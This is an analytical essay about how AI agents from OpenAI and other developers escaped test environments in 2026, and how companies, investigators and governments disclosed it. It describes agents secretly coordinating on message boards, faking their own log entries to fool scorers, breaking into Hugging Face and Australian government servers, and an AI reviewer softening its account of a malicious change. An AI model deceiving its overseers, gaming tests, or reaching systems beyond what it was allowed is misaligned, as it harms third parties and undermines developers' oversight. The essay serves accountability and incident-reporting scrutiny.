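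Accounts of why the agents attacked Hugging Face also changed. In July, OpenAI said that the agents had broken in to obtain the test's solutions, and Fortune (2026) repeated this when Hugging Face published its own analysis. METR found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of setting up the message board. They wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the answers, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's technical report, published the same day as METR's, still describes the agents as inferring that Hugging Face might host solutions.

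METR's version is less reassuring because it describes hundreds of agents organising to deceive their testers. The change seems to come from later discoveries, since METR relied on far more records than anyone could have read by 21 July. But OpenAI had stated the motive in its earlier account as fact.

Some of OpenAI's reassurances were true only because they were carefully limited. On 28 July, OpenAI added that no models planned for upcoming release had been involved in exploiting Hugging Face. The technical report later disclosed that a relative of its next model, Astra, had taken part in the attack on OpenAI's own systems, though OpenAI stressed that this was a separate model with different later training. The July statement was still accurate because it covered only Hugging Face.

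OpenAI also wrote on 28 July that it had found no other activity as severe as the "platform-level compromise" of Hugging Face. It put agents' entry into individual users' accounts on other services in a separate, milder category. Modal, a cloud company, made a similar distinction. In Axios' *Second OpenAI agent incident tied to cybersecurity testing benchmark* (2026), its technology chief said the platform "was not compromised in any way", because the agents had come in through something a customer had left open. Engineers need this distinction to know what to repair. But for the public, as with the valve company's definition of "failure", whoever makes the distinction decides what counts as an incident.

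### Warnings that stopped below the leadership

At Black Hat on 5 August, OpenAI staff described what had happened before July. OpenAI started work on an experimental model on 7 May, and agents began leaving each other notes within a day, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison built a timeline from the video of the talk and noticed that the speakers referred to training, whereas OpenAI's July statement had mentioned only a test. The difference matters because a model may keep behaviour it learns in training. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents behind the new message board in July came from a model it had trained while the earlier board existed.

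Willison's timeline includes a system failure caused by agents on 4 July, but no earlier point at which staff noticed the agents' activity. The technical report added two such points. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym test who were using the board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

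After the failure on 4 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of a shared system. The responders took the system offline and blocked the routes they knew about, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had found another way to exchange messages, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI says the message board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" in early July. Responders had identified the board on 27 June, eight days before the leaders turned their attention to the damaged system. If OpenAI's account is right, the responders' finding did not reach leaders in their own department, much as NASA's launch managers never heard about the O-rings. The account is also convenient for the company, and METR did not check it because OpenAI's response was outside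 the agreed scope.

OpenAI conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described the same facts more bluntly, saying that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. All of these alerts were in OpenAI's records before its first statement, which omitted them. Whether that omission was withholding depends on whether the alerts had reached the people who wrote the statement.

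Accounts also differ on how the two breaches were related. After the Black Hat talk, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had first broken into OpenAI's systems, failed to find what they needed, and then gone to Hugging Face. In its technical report, OpenAI treated the attacks on its own systems as separate. Fortune may have misunderstood a dense talk, or OpenAI may have revised its view in the three weeks between the talk and the report.

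### What METR was allowed to see

METR had proposed much broader inquiries. According to The Decoder, it wanted investigators of such incidents to ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs had taught them to misbehave. Answering those questions could take weeks or months, so METR accepted that a narrower first investigation could be useful.

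On 29 July, METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about what the agents had done and why. OpenAI limited the period to 26 June–13 July, which left out the first notes in May and the later attacks on its own systems. The agreement also did not cover how well OpenAI had investigated. METR therefore could not establish when OpenAI learned what its agents were doing.

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, did the work at OpenAI's offices. They had planned one two-day visit but returned twice. Their main evidence was transcripts, each recording one agent's reasoning and actions.

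| Visit | New material | What METR learned |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 280 transcripts that OpenAI had selected; the full message board, late on the last day | Too little for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | Explanations of how OpenAI had selected the transcripts | The transcripts covered only a minority of the activity |
| 15–16 August | About 1,200 transcripts, some of which METR already had | Agents had faked entries in their own records, and had worked together on several large projects |

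To measure the gap, METR drew 100 messages at random from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack, and METR could find the authors of only three of those in its transcripts. With such a small sample, the true share of attack messages whose authors were in the transcripts could have been anywhere from about 4% to 48%. OpenAI repeated the check with roughly 300 messages, put the share at about 30%, and invited METR back. On the third visit, METR identified the likely author of 99 out of 100 messages. Allowing for chance, it probably had transcripts for the authors of at least 95% of the messages.

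If METR had published after the first visit, its report would have been less detailed and more reassuring. It learned only on the third visit that agents had successfully faked some log entries, in about 7% of the transcripts. OpenAI deserves some credit for this, since it could have refused the extra visits. But METR had asked for broader data on 3 August, and OpenAI had at first preferred to go ahead without it because, it said, collecting the data would take too long.

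METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. It needed the models because most transcripts were far too long to read. GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which had taken part in the attack, did most of the reading. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, it softened its account of an agent's deceptive change to Hugging Face's files by not making clear that the change was malicious. A second AI reviewer then suggested that the first had overstated the problem.

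OpenAI commented on METR's drafts at least four times in August. The company could remove any non-public information, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, although METR's private report had more than a hundred. METR also changed "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" in response to OpenAI's feedback. It admitted that some of its judgement calls in drafting were affected by thinking about whether a harsh report would discourage other developers from letting investigators in, but it stood by its conclusions. Readers can't tell whether these changes made the text more accurate or merely gentler, which is also true of the lawyers' edits that Schwarcz and colleagues described.

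### Hawley's complaint about the redactions

On 9 September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI. In a letter to Sam Altman, quoted by MeriTalk, he complained that the company had "redacted many important details regarding this primary model", meaning the experimental model that supplied about 95% of the attacking agents. METR had written on the first page of its report that, except where noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions".

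METR marked several cuts in the text, including one about how OpenAI had trained and used the experimental model. That information would help explain why the agents behaved as they did. But METR's agreed questions did not cover training, so the cut could be important to Hawley without affecting METR's conclusions.

Hawley also objected that the investigators could not run the experimental model. METR confirms this and reports OpenAI's response that its own researchers had no access either, because the company had locked the model away after the attack. OpenAI cited intellectual property as its reason for the redactions. MeriTalk's article includes no direct reply from OpenAI to Hawley.

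His most serious charge was that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving and "let the evaluations continue anyway". METR's report cannot support this, since it did not examine what OpenAI knew. OpenAI's report partly supports it, because staff saw the alert on 27 June and let the test continue. At that point they knew about misbehaviour on OpenAI's network, but nothing published shows that anyone at OpenAI knew before 20 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

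Other critics faulted the arrangement itself. As Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, the policy researcher Peter Wildeford said that OpenAI's terms had made a truly independent investigation impossible. David Krueger of the University of Montreal pointed out that groups like METR need to stay on good terms with the companies that give them access. METR had already argued that bringing in outsiders during an investigation sets an excellent precedent. Without the visits, the public would have had only OpenAI's report on the agents' reasoning.

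### The German wiki

Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective revealed the second message board on 4 September, without OpenAI's help. They reported that agents had taken over DSEwiki, a German programming site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Since mid-May, the agents had used it to trade test answers and advice on getting round restrictions.

News reports of the same findings gave different totals. Nolan reported more than 15,000 edits over about two months, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported roughly 17,000 posts, and Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reported 18,000 messages over six weeks. These may be counts of different things. The highest figure was published first and the lowest last, over a weekend, so anyone who compared the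 totals without checking what each one counted might think the incident was a sixth smaller than first reported.

OpenAI's position changed quickly. At first, a spokesperson would not say whether the agents were OpenAI's or when the company had learned about them, and pointed out that the researchers had not let it review their findings, according to TechCrunch's *Another swarm of OpenAI agents reached the open internet* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reported that the company acknowledged on 5 September that the agents were its own. OpenAI said it had not disclosed the episode earlier because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. The company also promised a framework for reporting such incidents.

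This defence has some merit. The agents used both boards to cheat on tests, and nine days earlier METR had mentioned in a footnote that several OpenAI researchers had described a general tendency among these models to create unauthorised message boards since at least May. But a footnote on page 25 is a limited disclosure, and METR's terms had kept it from investigating whether the July incident was part of a wider pattern. The wiki also belonged to someone else. Its moderators had been deleting the agents' pages in June, but OpenAI had not publicly explained where the pages came from.

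It is harder to establish when OpenAI knew about the wiki. The Nightingale researchers noticed that the posts stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI viewed the site, and inferred that staff had found the agents and shut them down. If the activity began in mid-May and lasted six to nine weeks, it ended by about mid-July. If the inference and the dates are right, someone at OpenAI knew about the wiki around the time of the company's first statement on Hugging Face, before the company had shared any "similar" incident.

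According to Nolan, unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. Nolan also reports that OpenAI denied its lawyers had pressured employees, but that denial does not settle the allegation about executives. OpenAI did not say when it had learned of the wiki.

Lawmakers and the European Commission may have known more or less than the public. After the Hugging Face attack, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and Ryan said that it refused to answer. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when the report had arrived. At the end of July, one of Reuters' sources said, as relayed by CTech, that none of the agents in other cases OpenAI was investigating were believed to have left the company's own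 network. This reassurance is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own update of 28 July, which mentioned outside accounts that agents had entered during other tests.

### Slow to find or slow to tell

OpenAI could reasonably have needed weeks to discover some of this. The store that held the main message board contained about 20 million files and folders, including 1.2 million messages or message fragments. METR spent six days on a defined part of the material, using AI models to read it, and still thought it had probably missed errors.

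Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and they gave no times for individual actions, so METR had to reconstruct the times. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) had recommended that developers keep activity logs and details of an agent's tools for investigators to request. Exact times would have been especially useful because the test for withholding depends on dates.

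Large logs do not explain why OpenAI was slow to report what its staff already knew. OpenAI took one day to announce that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, which had already made the attack public. It took much longer to disclose events that no outsider knew about: 31 days for the intrusion that responders had found on 5 July, 60 days for the alert of 27 June, and about three months for what a team had seen in late May. Etienne similarly found that French chemical plants mostly reported accidents that other people could see.

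OpenAI can reply that an early alert meant little until investigators had connected it to something. That is probably true of the May observation, which came seven weeks before the attack. The argument is less convincing for the 5 July intrusion, because staff understood it well enough to report the underlying software fault to the manufacturer the next day.

Outsiders also showed that some searches were quick once people knew what to look for. Within hours of the wiki report, the German researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller gave the published data to his own AI agent and told it to look for the same odd names and phrases elsewhere, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). By 9 September, researchers had found at least 12 more sites, according to Nolan's *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (2026).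 OpenAI could have run a similar search with better data, because it had the agents' transcripts. The size of the logs is therefore a weaker excuse for the gaps in the company's knowledge in September than in July.

### Evidence from public archives

Transluce used a different source, the traces that agents leave on public services. Agents often fetch web pages through services that keep copies, so their requests remain visible after the developer's test ends. On 23 September, Transluce reported that agents had probed public data services as early as March. OpenAI had dated the behaviour that led to the Hugging Face attack to May. The dates do not necessarily conflict, because OpenAI was describing message boards, while Transluce was describing agents that tried to force their way to data.

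A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) described more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education site on 17 June, including one crude hacking attempt that failed. The agents seemed to be looking up school statistics for a published test of web research. More than 10,000 requests carried a tag beginning with "oai", and nearly all of these matched the data needed for one question in the test.

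Cable and colleagues had told the department about the attempt on 25 September, the day OpenAI's probing of government sites became national news. The department said it had seen no effect on its services. The researchers found no case of agents obtaining information that was not already public. They were more cautious about 899 requests to Canada's national archive, 13 of which were attempted attacks, and did not confidently attribute the requests to OpenAI.

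Transluce could look at any month in these archives without anyone's permission, but it could not see why an agent had made a request or, in some cases, whose agent it was. It also saw only agents that used a service with a public record. METR could read the agents' reasoning in its transcripts, but only within dates that OpenAI had chosen.

### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's first statement. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. Reuters reported a fourth incident on 9 September. Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) note in *Deviant Machines* that Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access. In one case, a model published a malicious software package that 15 machines installed.

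So some of these incidents had stayed out of public view for up to three months. The dates suggest that OpenAI's disclosure either prompted Anthropic to search its logs or made it easier for Anthropic to publish what it had found. The increase from three cases to four is an honest revision if Anthropic discovered the fourth after July, but if staff already had it on a list in July, the first count was too low when the company published it.

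Anthropic's wording was harsher than OpenAI's. It described some of its models' conduct as "recklessness" and "biased reasoning", by which it meant that a model interpreted evidence selectively to justify carrying on. OpenAI preferred "misalignment". Lemieux and Abouzeid of Georgetown University object that this is the developer's word and keeps attention on the model rather than on the websites and people it affected.

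Google confirmed an incident only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it, as OpenAI did with the wiki. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg said in mid-September that Meta had delayed a model called Muse over safety and security concerns. Outsiders can learn from such an announcement that a company was worried, but not what its agents had done. Nobody can rank the four companies by these disclosures, because the one that reports the most incidents may have had the most or may have looked hardest for them.

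In October, volunteers writing for Transluce described other developers' agents, built on MiniMax, GLM and Grok models, that tried to get round website restrictions during tests. In other posts, the volunteers could not identify the model or the company running it.

### Incidents that never enter the record

Lemieux and Abouzeid used theories from criminology to study 18 incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. They warn that their record is "selected by disclosure and by observed departure". It includes only incidents that somebody noticed and made public, and it has few cases of agents that met the same obstacle and stopped rather than break a rule. They therefore treat their findings as plausible explanations and do not estimate how often agents misbehave.

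One case comes closer to providing a rate. In late July, the AI Security Institute tested agents with the internet deliberately switched on and reported that they took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. The figure applies only to that set of tests, but because the institute published the total number of runs, readers can compare it with later figures. METR gives a looser comparison for the Hugging Face attack. About 1,200 agents used the message board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched, but many of the others may never have come across it.

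Two independent lists of incidents would allow a rough estimate of how many nobody has reported. Suppose a developer's private log contains 20 incidents and outside researchers find 10, of which 4 are also in the log. The log then seems to include about 40% of all incidents, which suggests a total of around 50, including 24 that neither side has found. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. The estimate will be too low if some incidents, such as a noisy attack on a public website, are easy for both sides to find. Outsiders also can't make the estimate without the developer's private log.

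## How did news of the Medicare breach reach the Australian government?

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website of Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. On 23 November, Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament after Senator Fatima Payman asked for them. The documents show what happened to OpenAI's notice of the breach after it arrived. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct who heard what, and when.

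### From the portal to the prime minister

OpenAI had asked an experimental model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model was for internal use and lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. It was supposed to rely on published figures. Between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia (still 18 June in California), it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website that provides spending figures and other statistics. It found a way to run commands on the website's server without an account or password, and used this to retrieve non-public files.

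OpenAI's security team found the breach while reviewing old training and test runs after the Hugging Face attack, and had recorded it internally by 12 August. At 2.42 am on 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia at its public address for reporting security flaws. The agency's cybersecurity staff checked that inbox once a day and did not notice the email until 2.12 pm on Friday, 11 September. On Monday they began testing whether the flaw was real and making the system more secure. On Tuesday, 15 September, they confirmed the flaw, and the agency reported OpenAI's notice to the Australian Cyber Security Centre.

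The minister heard about the breach at the end of that week. The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the National Cyber Security Coordinator heard nine days after OpenAI sent the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in New York on 24 September.

| Interval | Length | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Breach to OpenAI's internal record (19 June–12 August) | Up to 54 days | Apparently nobody |
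| Internal record to email (12 August–10 September) | At least 29 days | OpenAI |
| Email to prime minister's office (10–19 September) | 9 days | OpenAI and, from 11 September, Services Australia |
| Prime minister's office to the public (19–24 September) | 5 days | OpenAI and the government |

News reports often gave the delay as 84 days, counting from the breach on 18 June (American time) to the email. That figure combines the time OpenAI took to find the breach with the time it took to tell anyone. OpenAI was responsible for about two thirds of the 43 days between the internal record and the public announcement, and the government for the rest.

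The government spent some of its nine days on necessary checks, since anyone can write to a public inbox and claim to be OpenAI. But OpenAI had offered in the email to brief the agency's security team and supply evidence. Services Australia did not contact the company for details until 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian. A phone call on the 11th might have established within hours whether the email was genuine.

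Albanese mentioned little of this at first. In the transcript *Press conference* (Prime Minister of Australia, 2026), he called it unacceptable that OpenAI had taken until 10 September to notify the government and had then used a public mailbox. When a journalist asked how long the government had taken to pick up the email, he said that the agency had reported to the Cyber Security Centre on 15 September. He didn't mention that agency staff had found the email four days earlier, though he may not have known. He said the timing of his own announcement was due to "ascertaining the facts", but the tabled messages show that government staff also worried that OpenAI might go public before they were ready.

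### From "vulnerability" to "hacked"

The name for the event changed several times on the way.

| Date | Speaker | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 10 September | OpenAI, to the agency | "a security vulnerability" |
| 14 September | The agency's head of information security, to other executives | "a potential vulnerability" |
| 24 September | Albanese | An agent "infiltrated" a government website |
| 24 September | Richard Marles, acting prime minister | The agent "effectively hacked into" the portal |
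| 24 September | OpenAI, to the press | "our models took actions we did not intend" |
| 28 September | OpenAI's apology | Access "in ways they were not authorised to" |
| 6 October | OpenAI, to a parliamentary inquiry | Accidental and "not super-sophisticated" |

OpenAI's email began with the "vulnerability" in the server. The flaw was real, but beginning with it made OpenAI sound like a researcher reporting somebody else's mistake. TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful* quotes OpenAI's advice that the agency "investigate the vulnerability and assess the changes needed to prevent it". Further down, OpenAI disclosed the intrusion, writing that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server and read it back.

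Services Australia's security staff first checked whether the flaw existed, as is normal after a tip-off about a vulnerability. If OpenAI had opened with "our model entered your server in June", they might have started by asking what the model had taken. Garrett McDonald, the agency's head of information security, had good reason to tell other executives that the vulnerability was only "potential", since his team had not confirmed it. But if that was all he told them, he left out that OpenAI had reported an actual intrusion.

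OpenAI's first public account disclosed less than its private email to the agency. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that on 24 September OpenAI described the accessed material as aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Two weeks earlier, it had told the agency that the model had also read parts of the files and written one. When Albanese mentioned in New York that the model had written files, Novaknown treated this as an allegation that OpenAI's published account did not corroborate, although OpenAI had already confirmed it in its email to the agency.

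Marles was harsh about the Medicare portal but too reassuring about the other websites the agents had visited. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australia’s Medicare Portal, Government Launches Probe* (2026) quotes him as saying that on three other government sites the agent had behaved as "a member of the public might". IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI's apology four days later gave a different account. Agents had used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health reporting system, and had tried unsuccessfully to get past access controls at the Institute of Health and Welfare. A model had also obtained configuration details and logs from the system behind the New South Wales crime statistics bureau's public mapping tool. Marles may have been repeating what OpenAI had told the government by then. But that same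 day, the premiers of Victoria and New South Wales said Albanese had told them the breach affected their agencies.

Marles also dropped a caveat. Albanese said that no personal information "is believed to have been accessed at this stage", and that investigations were continuing. In an interview quoted in Raj's *OpenAI agent breached Australian govt website in July*, Marles said that "no personal information has been accessed here". OpenAI's apology included claims both with and without a caveat, saying in one place that its review to date had found no evidence of access to medical records and in another that individual patient records "were not accessed".

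The stronger version is probably true. According to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026), officials said the portal contains aggregate statistics and is separate from the systems that handle individual claims. That is better evidence than a search of the model's logs, because a model could not have copied patient records from a server that did not hold them. It still depends on the two systems having been separate, which the forensic investigation could check.

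Ministers had a motive to make the breach sound serious, since the government wanted stricter rules for AI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026) reports that the government used the breach to support its case for joining an international call to control frontier models. Even so, "hacked" fairly describes making someone else's server carry out instructions without permission. Marles also described the impact as "relatively minor".

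### Whether the model took credentials

In its email of 10 September, OpenAI wrote that its review had found "no evidence" that the model had accessed "patient-level records, personal information or credentials". Credentials are passwords, access keys and similar means of logging in. But in its apology of 28 September, as reproduced by IT-Online, OpenAI wrote that the model had "retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files". Anews and Mediafax's *Compania OpenAI și-a cerut scuze public după ce modele sale au spart*, a Romanian report that cites Politico, also list credentials among the material the model accessed at Services Australia. The sentence in the apology concerns the Medicare portal, so it does not refer to the access key in Victoria.

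OpenAI's account therefore became less reassuring on a point that matters in practice. An agency should replace its credentials at once if it learns that someone has copied them, in case they still work, but it may reasonably turn to other tasks first if it reads that there is "no evidence" of copying.

The change could be an honest revision. OpenAI had told the agency that the model read parts of its settings, and settings files often contain passwords. A reviewer may have noticed a password only after 10 September. "No evidence" was also a weaker claim than "no credentials", and would have been true if nobody had yet found any credentials. But if the internal record of 12 August already mentioned credentials, the email was false when OpenAI sent it. Dated versions of that record would show which explanation is right, as would any message in which OpenAI corrected the email before publishing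 its apology.

In either case, OpenAI should have told Services Australia as soon as it knew. According to TechRadar, the company wrote in its expanded apology that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner and kept the Australian agencies updated as it learned more.

### The hearing on 6 October

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, flew to Sydney to answer questions from the parliamentary committee on AI, and began with an apology. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he conceded that the company's response "was not good enough" and that it "should have informed the impacted parties much sooner". He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and had learned that it is better to inform people "even with partial information".

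His explanation is plausible, because the team was reviewing billions of runs and a single transcript can be hard to interpret. But after at least 29 more days of work, OpenAI sent a five-paragraph email that was wrong or incomplete about credentials. It could have sent most of that email in August and said the review was continuing. The agency could then have fixed the flaw nearly a month earlier, leaving less time for someone with worse intentions to find it.

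OpenAI also missed an opportunity to tell the government in person. Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 September, at least 20 days after the company's security team had recorded the breach and nine days before the email. According to Bot Mutiny, Marles said that Altman did not mention the breach. The internal record of 12 August shows that the security team knew about it, but not whether Altman did. He either withheld the news from Marles or had not received it from the security team. Altman declined to appear at the hearing and sent Kwon instead, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

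Aaron Violi, an opposition member, asked Kwon whether staff had used AI to write the email. Kwon said he did not think so but would check. HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI* relays a later Guardian report that OpenAI's legal and security teams had used AI for parts of the text, including word choice. A source told the Guardian that people had reviewed the final version and sent it. Kwon's answer was honest even if it was wrong, because he had made clear that he was not certain. The legal team's involvement may help explain the restrained wording, although the report does not identify who chose "vulnerability".

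Kwon agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent the email. To its credit, OpenAI, unlike the managers of the French chemical plant, volunteered an incident that no outsider had noticed. It did so while Australia was still only considering whether to make reporting AI incidents mandatory. The address it used was also a legitimate place to report a software flaw, though poorly suited to admitting an intrusion.

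The timing makes it harder to tell why OpenAI finally wrote. It sent the email on the morning of 9 September, California time. Outside researchers had exposed the German wiki five days earlier and were finding more websites that OpenAI's agents had used. The company may have expected somebody to find the Australian traces too. It had also just promised a framework for disclosing such incidents, so the email could equally have been a first attempt at better disclosure. By the end of September, Albanese was describing OpenAI as "very constructive and open", according to Mediafax.

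Kwon told the committee that OpenAI would now notify affected organisations immediately and send regular updates, and that it was extending its review of agent activity back to November 2025. By the time he testified, the company had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites. The fifth was a fire history service in New South Wales, where a model researching wildfires had used specially written queries to infer details of the database that were not meant to be public.

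OpenAI has also changed its model training by blocking live internet access in the research environments concerned and giving models stored copies of web pages instead. It claims that its current monitoring would have detected the June activity and called staff for an urgent review. An independent evaluator could test this claim by running the new monitoring system on records of the Medicare breach and of other intrusions that the engineers had not seen when they designed the system.

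## What must AI developers report, and who can check it?

No Australian law required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the largest AI models to report certain incidents, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. All three states define a "critical safety incident" the same way, so the wording of that definition largely determines which incidents their governments will learn about.

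### California's four kinds of incident

California's SB 53 applies to developers of "frontier models", general-purpose models whose training takes more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. AGORA's copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of critical safety incident.

| Kind | Event | Harm required |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Someone accesses, changes or copies a model's weights without permission | Death or bodily injury |
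| Catastrophe | A catastrophic risk materialises | Yes |
| Loss of control | The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception | A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk" | None, but tests designed to elicit the behaviour do not count |

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer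 or user.

The theft of a leading model's weights would not fall into the first category if nobody had yet been harmed. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators amended the bill to limit some of the categories to actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. The report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

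Under the reporting section, a developer that learns more after filing "may" amend its report but does not have to. The section also does not require the developer to notify the organisation whose systems its model entered. Even if the Medicare breach had qualified, OpenAI could have complied by reporting it to the California government without telling Services Australia, unless another law required a notice.

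California's public-records law does not apply to these reports, because legislators thought publishing them could endanger the public or hinder the response to an incident. Cal OES may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. From January 2027 it must also produce an annual report with anonymised totals. Members of the public can also submit reports through a confidential portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The office is only required to review reports from developers.

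Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The maximum is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue. The same penalty applies to materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable under the circumstances.

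New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have shorter deadlines.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent safety audits | Not required | Not required | Required |

The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they determine that one has occurred or learn enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. The reasonable-belief standard makes it harder for a company to postpone the deadline by leaving its investigation formally open. New York also exempts the reports from public disclosure. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026) sets penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

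New York's rules take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives the same effective date as New York's, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says large developers' duties begin a year later. According to the Illinois Senate Democrats, developers in Illinois will report to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general.

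### Was the Hugging Face attack reportable?

In July, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) compared the attack with the definition. The first three categories did not apply because nobody had died or been injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. Whether the fourth applied depended on three contested points.

The first was whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. They had got round restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen information, but Arnold and Llerena pointed out that the public did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide this. They might simply have used every available means to solve the task. The evidence for deception became much stronger on 26 August, when METR reported that agents had faked entries in their activity records.

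The second condition was that the attack had happened "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Arnold and Llerena thought this was arguably met because, although the agents were taking a test, nobody had designed ExploitGym to see whether they would deceive OpenAI or attack a real company.

They found the third point, materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to satisfy. The agents had carried out a cyberattack without human supervision and had escaped their developer's control, two kinds of conduct included in the statute's definition of catastrophic risk. But the attack fell short of the definition's scale, since it did limited financial damage and was a long way from causing mass injury.

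The word "materially" allows both readings. Suppose the attack led experts to raise their estimate of the yearly risk of a catastrophe from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. The estimate has doubled, which sounds material, but it has risen by only 0.01 percentage points, which may not.

Arnold and Llerena concluded that it was unclear whether SB 53 covered the attack. But Jonathan Snow, a state official at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson told the site that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Snow spoke 16 days before METR published its evidence of faked records, so he may have had weaker evidence of deception than is now available. No court has ruled on whether the attack was reportable.

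Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local he believed his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. Wiener has an interest in showing that the veto was a mistake, but SB 1047 would also have required annual outside audits, which SB 53 does not require.

### How a definition filters reports

A company has to report only if every condition holds. Suppose its lawyer sees a 70% chance that the agents' conduct counts as deception, an 80% chance that the test was not designed to elicit it, and a 30% chance that it demonstrated materially increased risk. If these judgements are independent, the chance that all three conditions hold is only about 17%. The lawyer can honestly advise against reporting, even though two of the three conditions are probably met.

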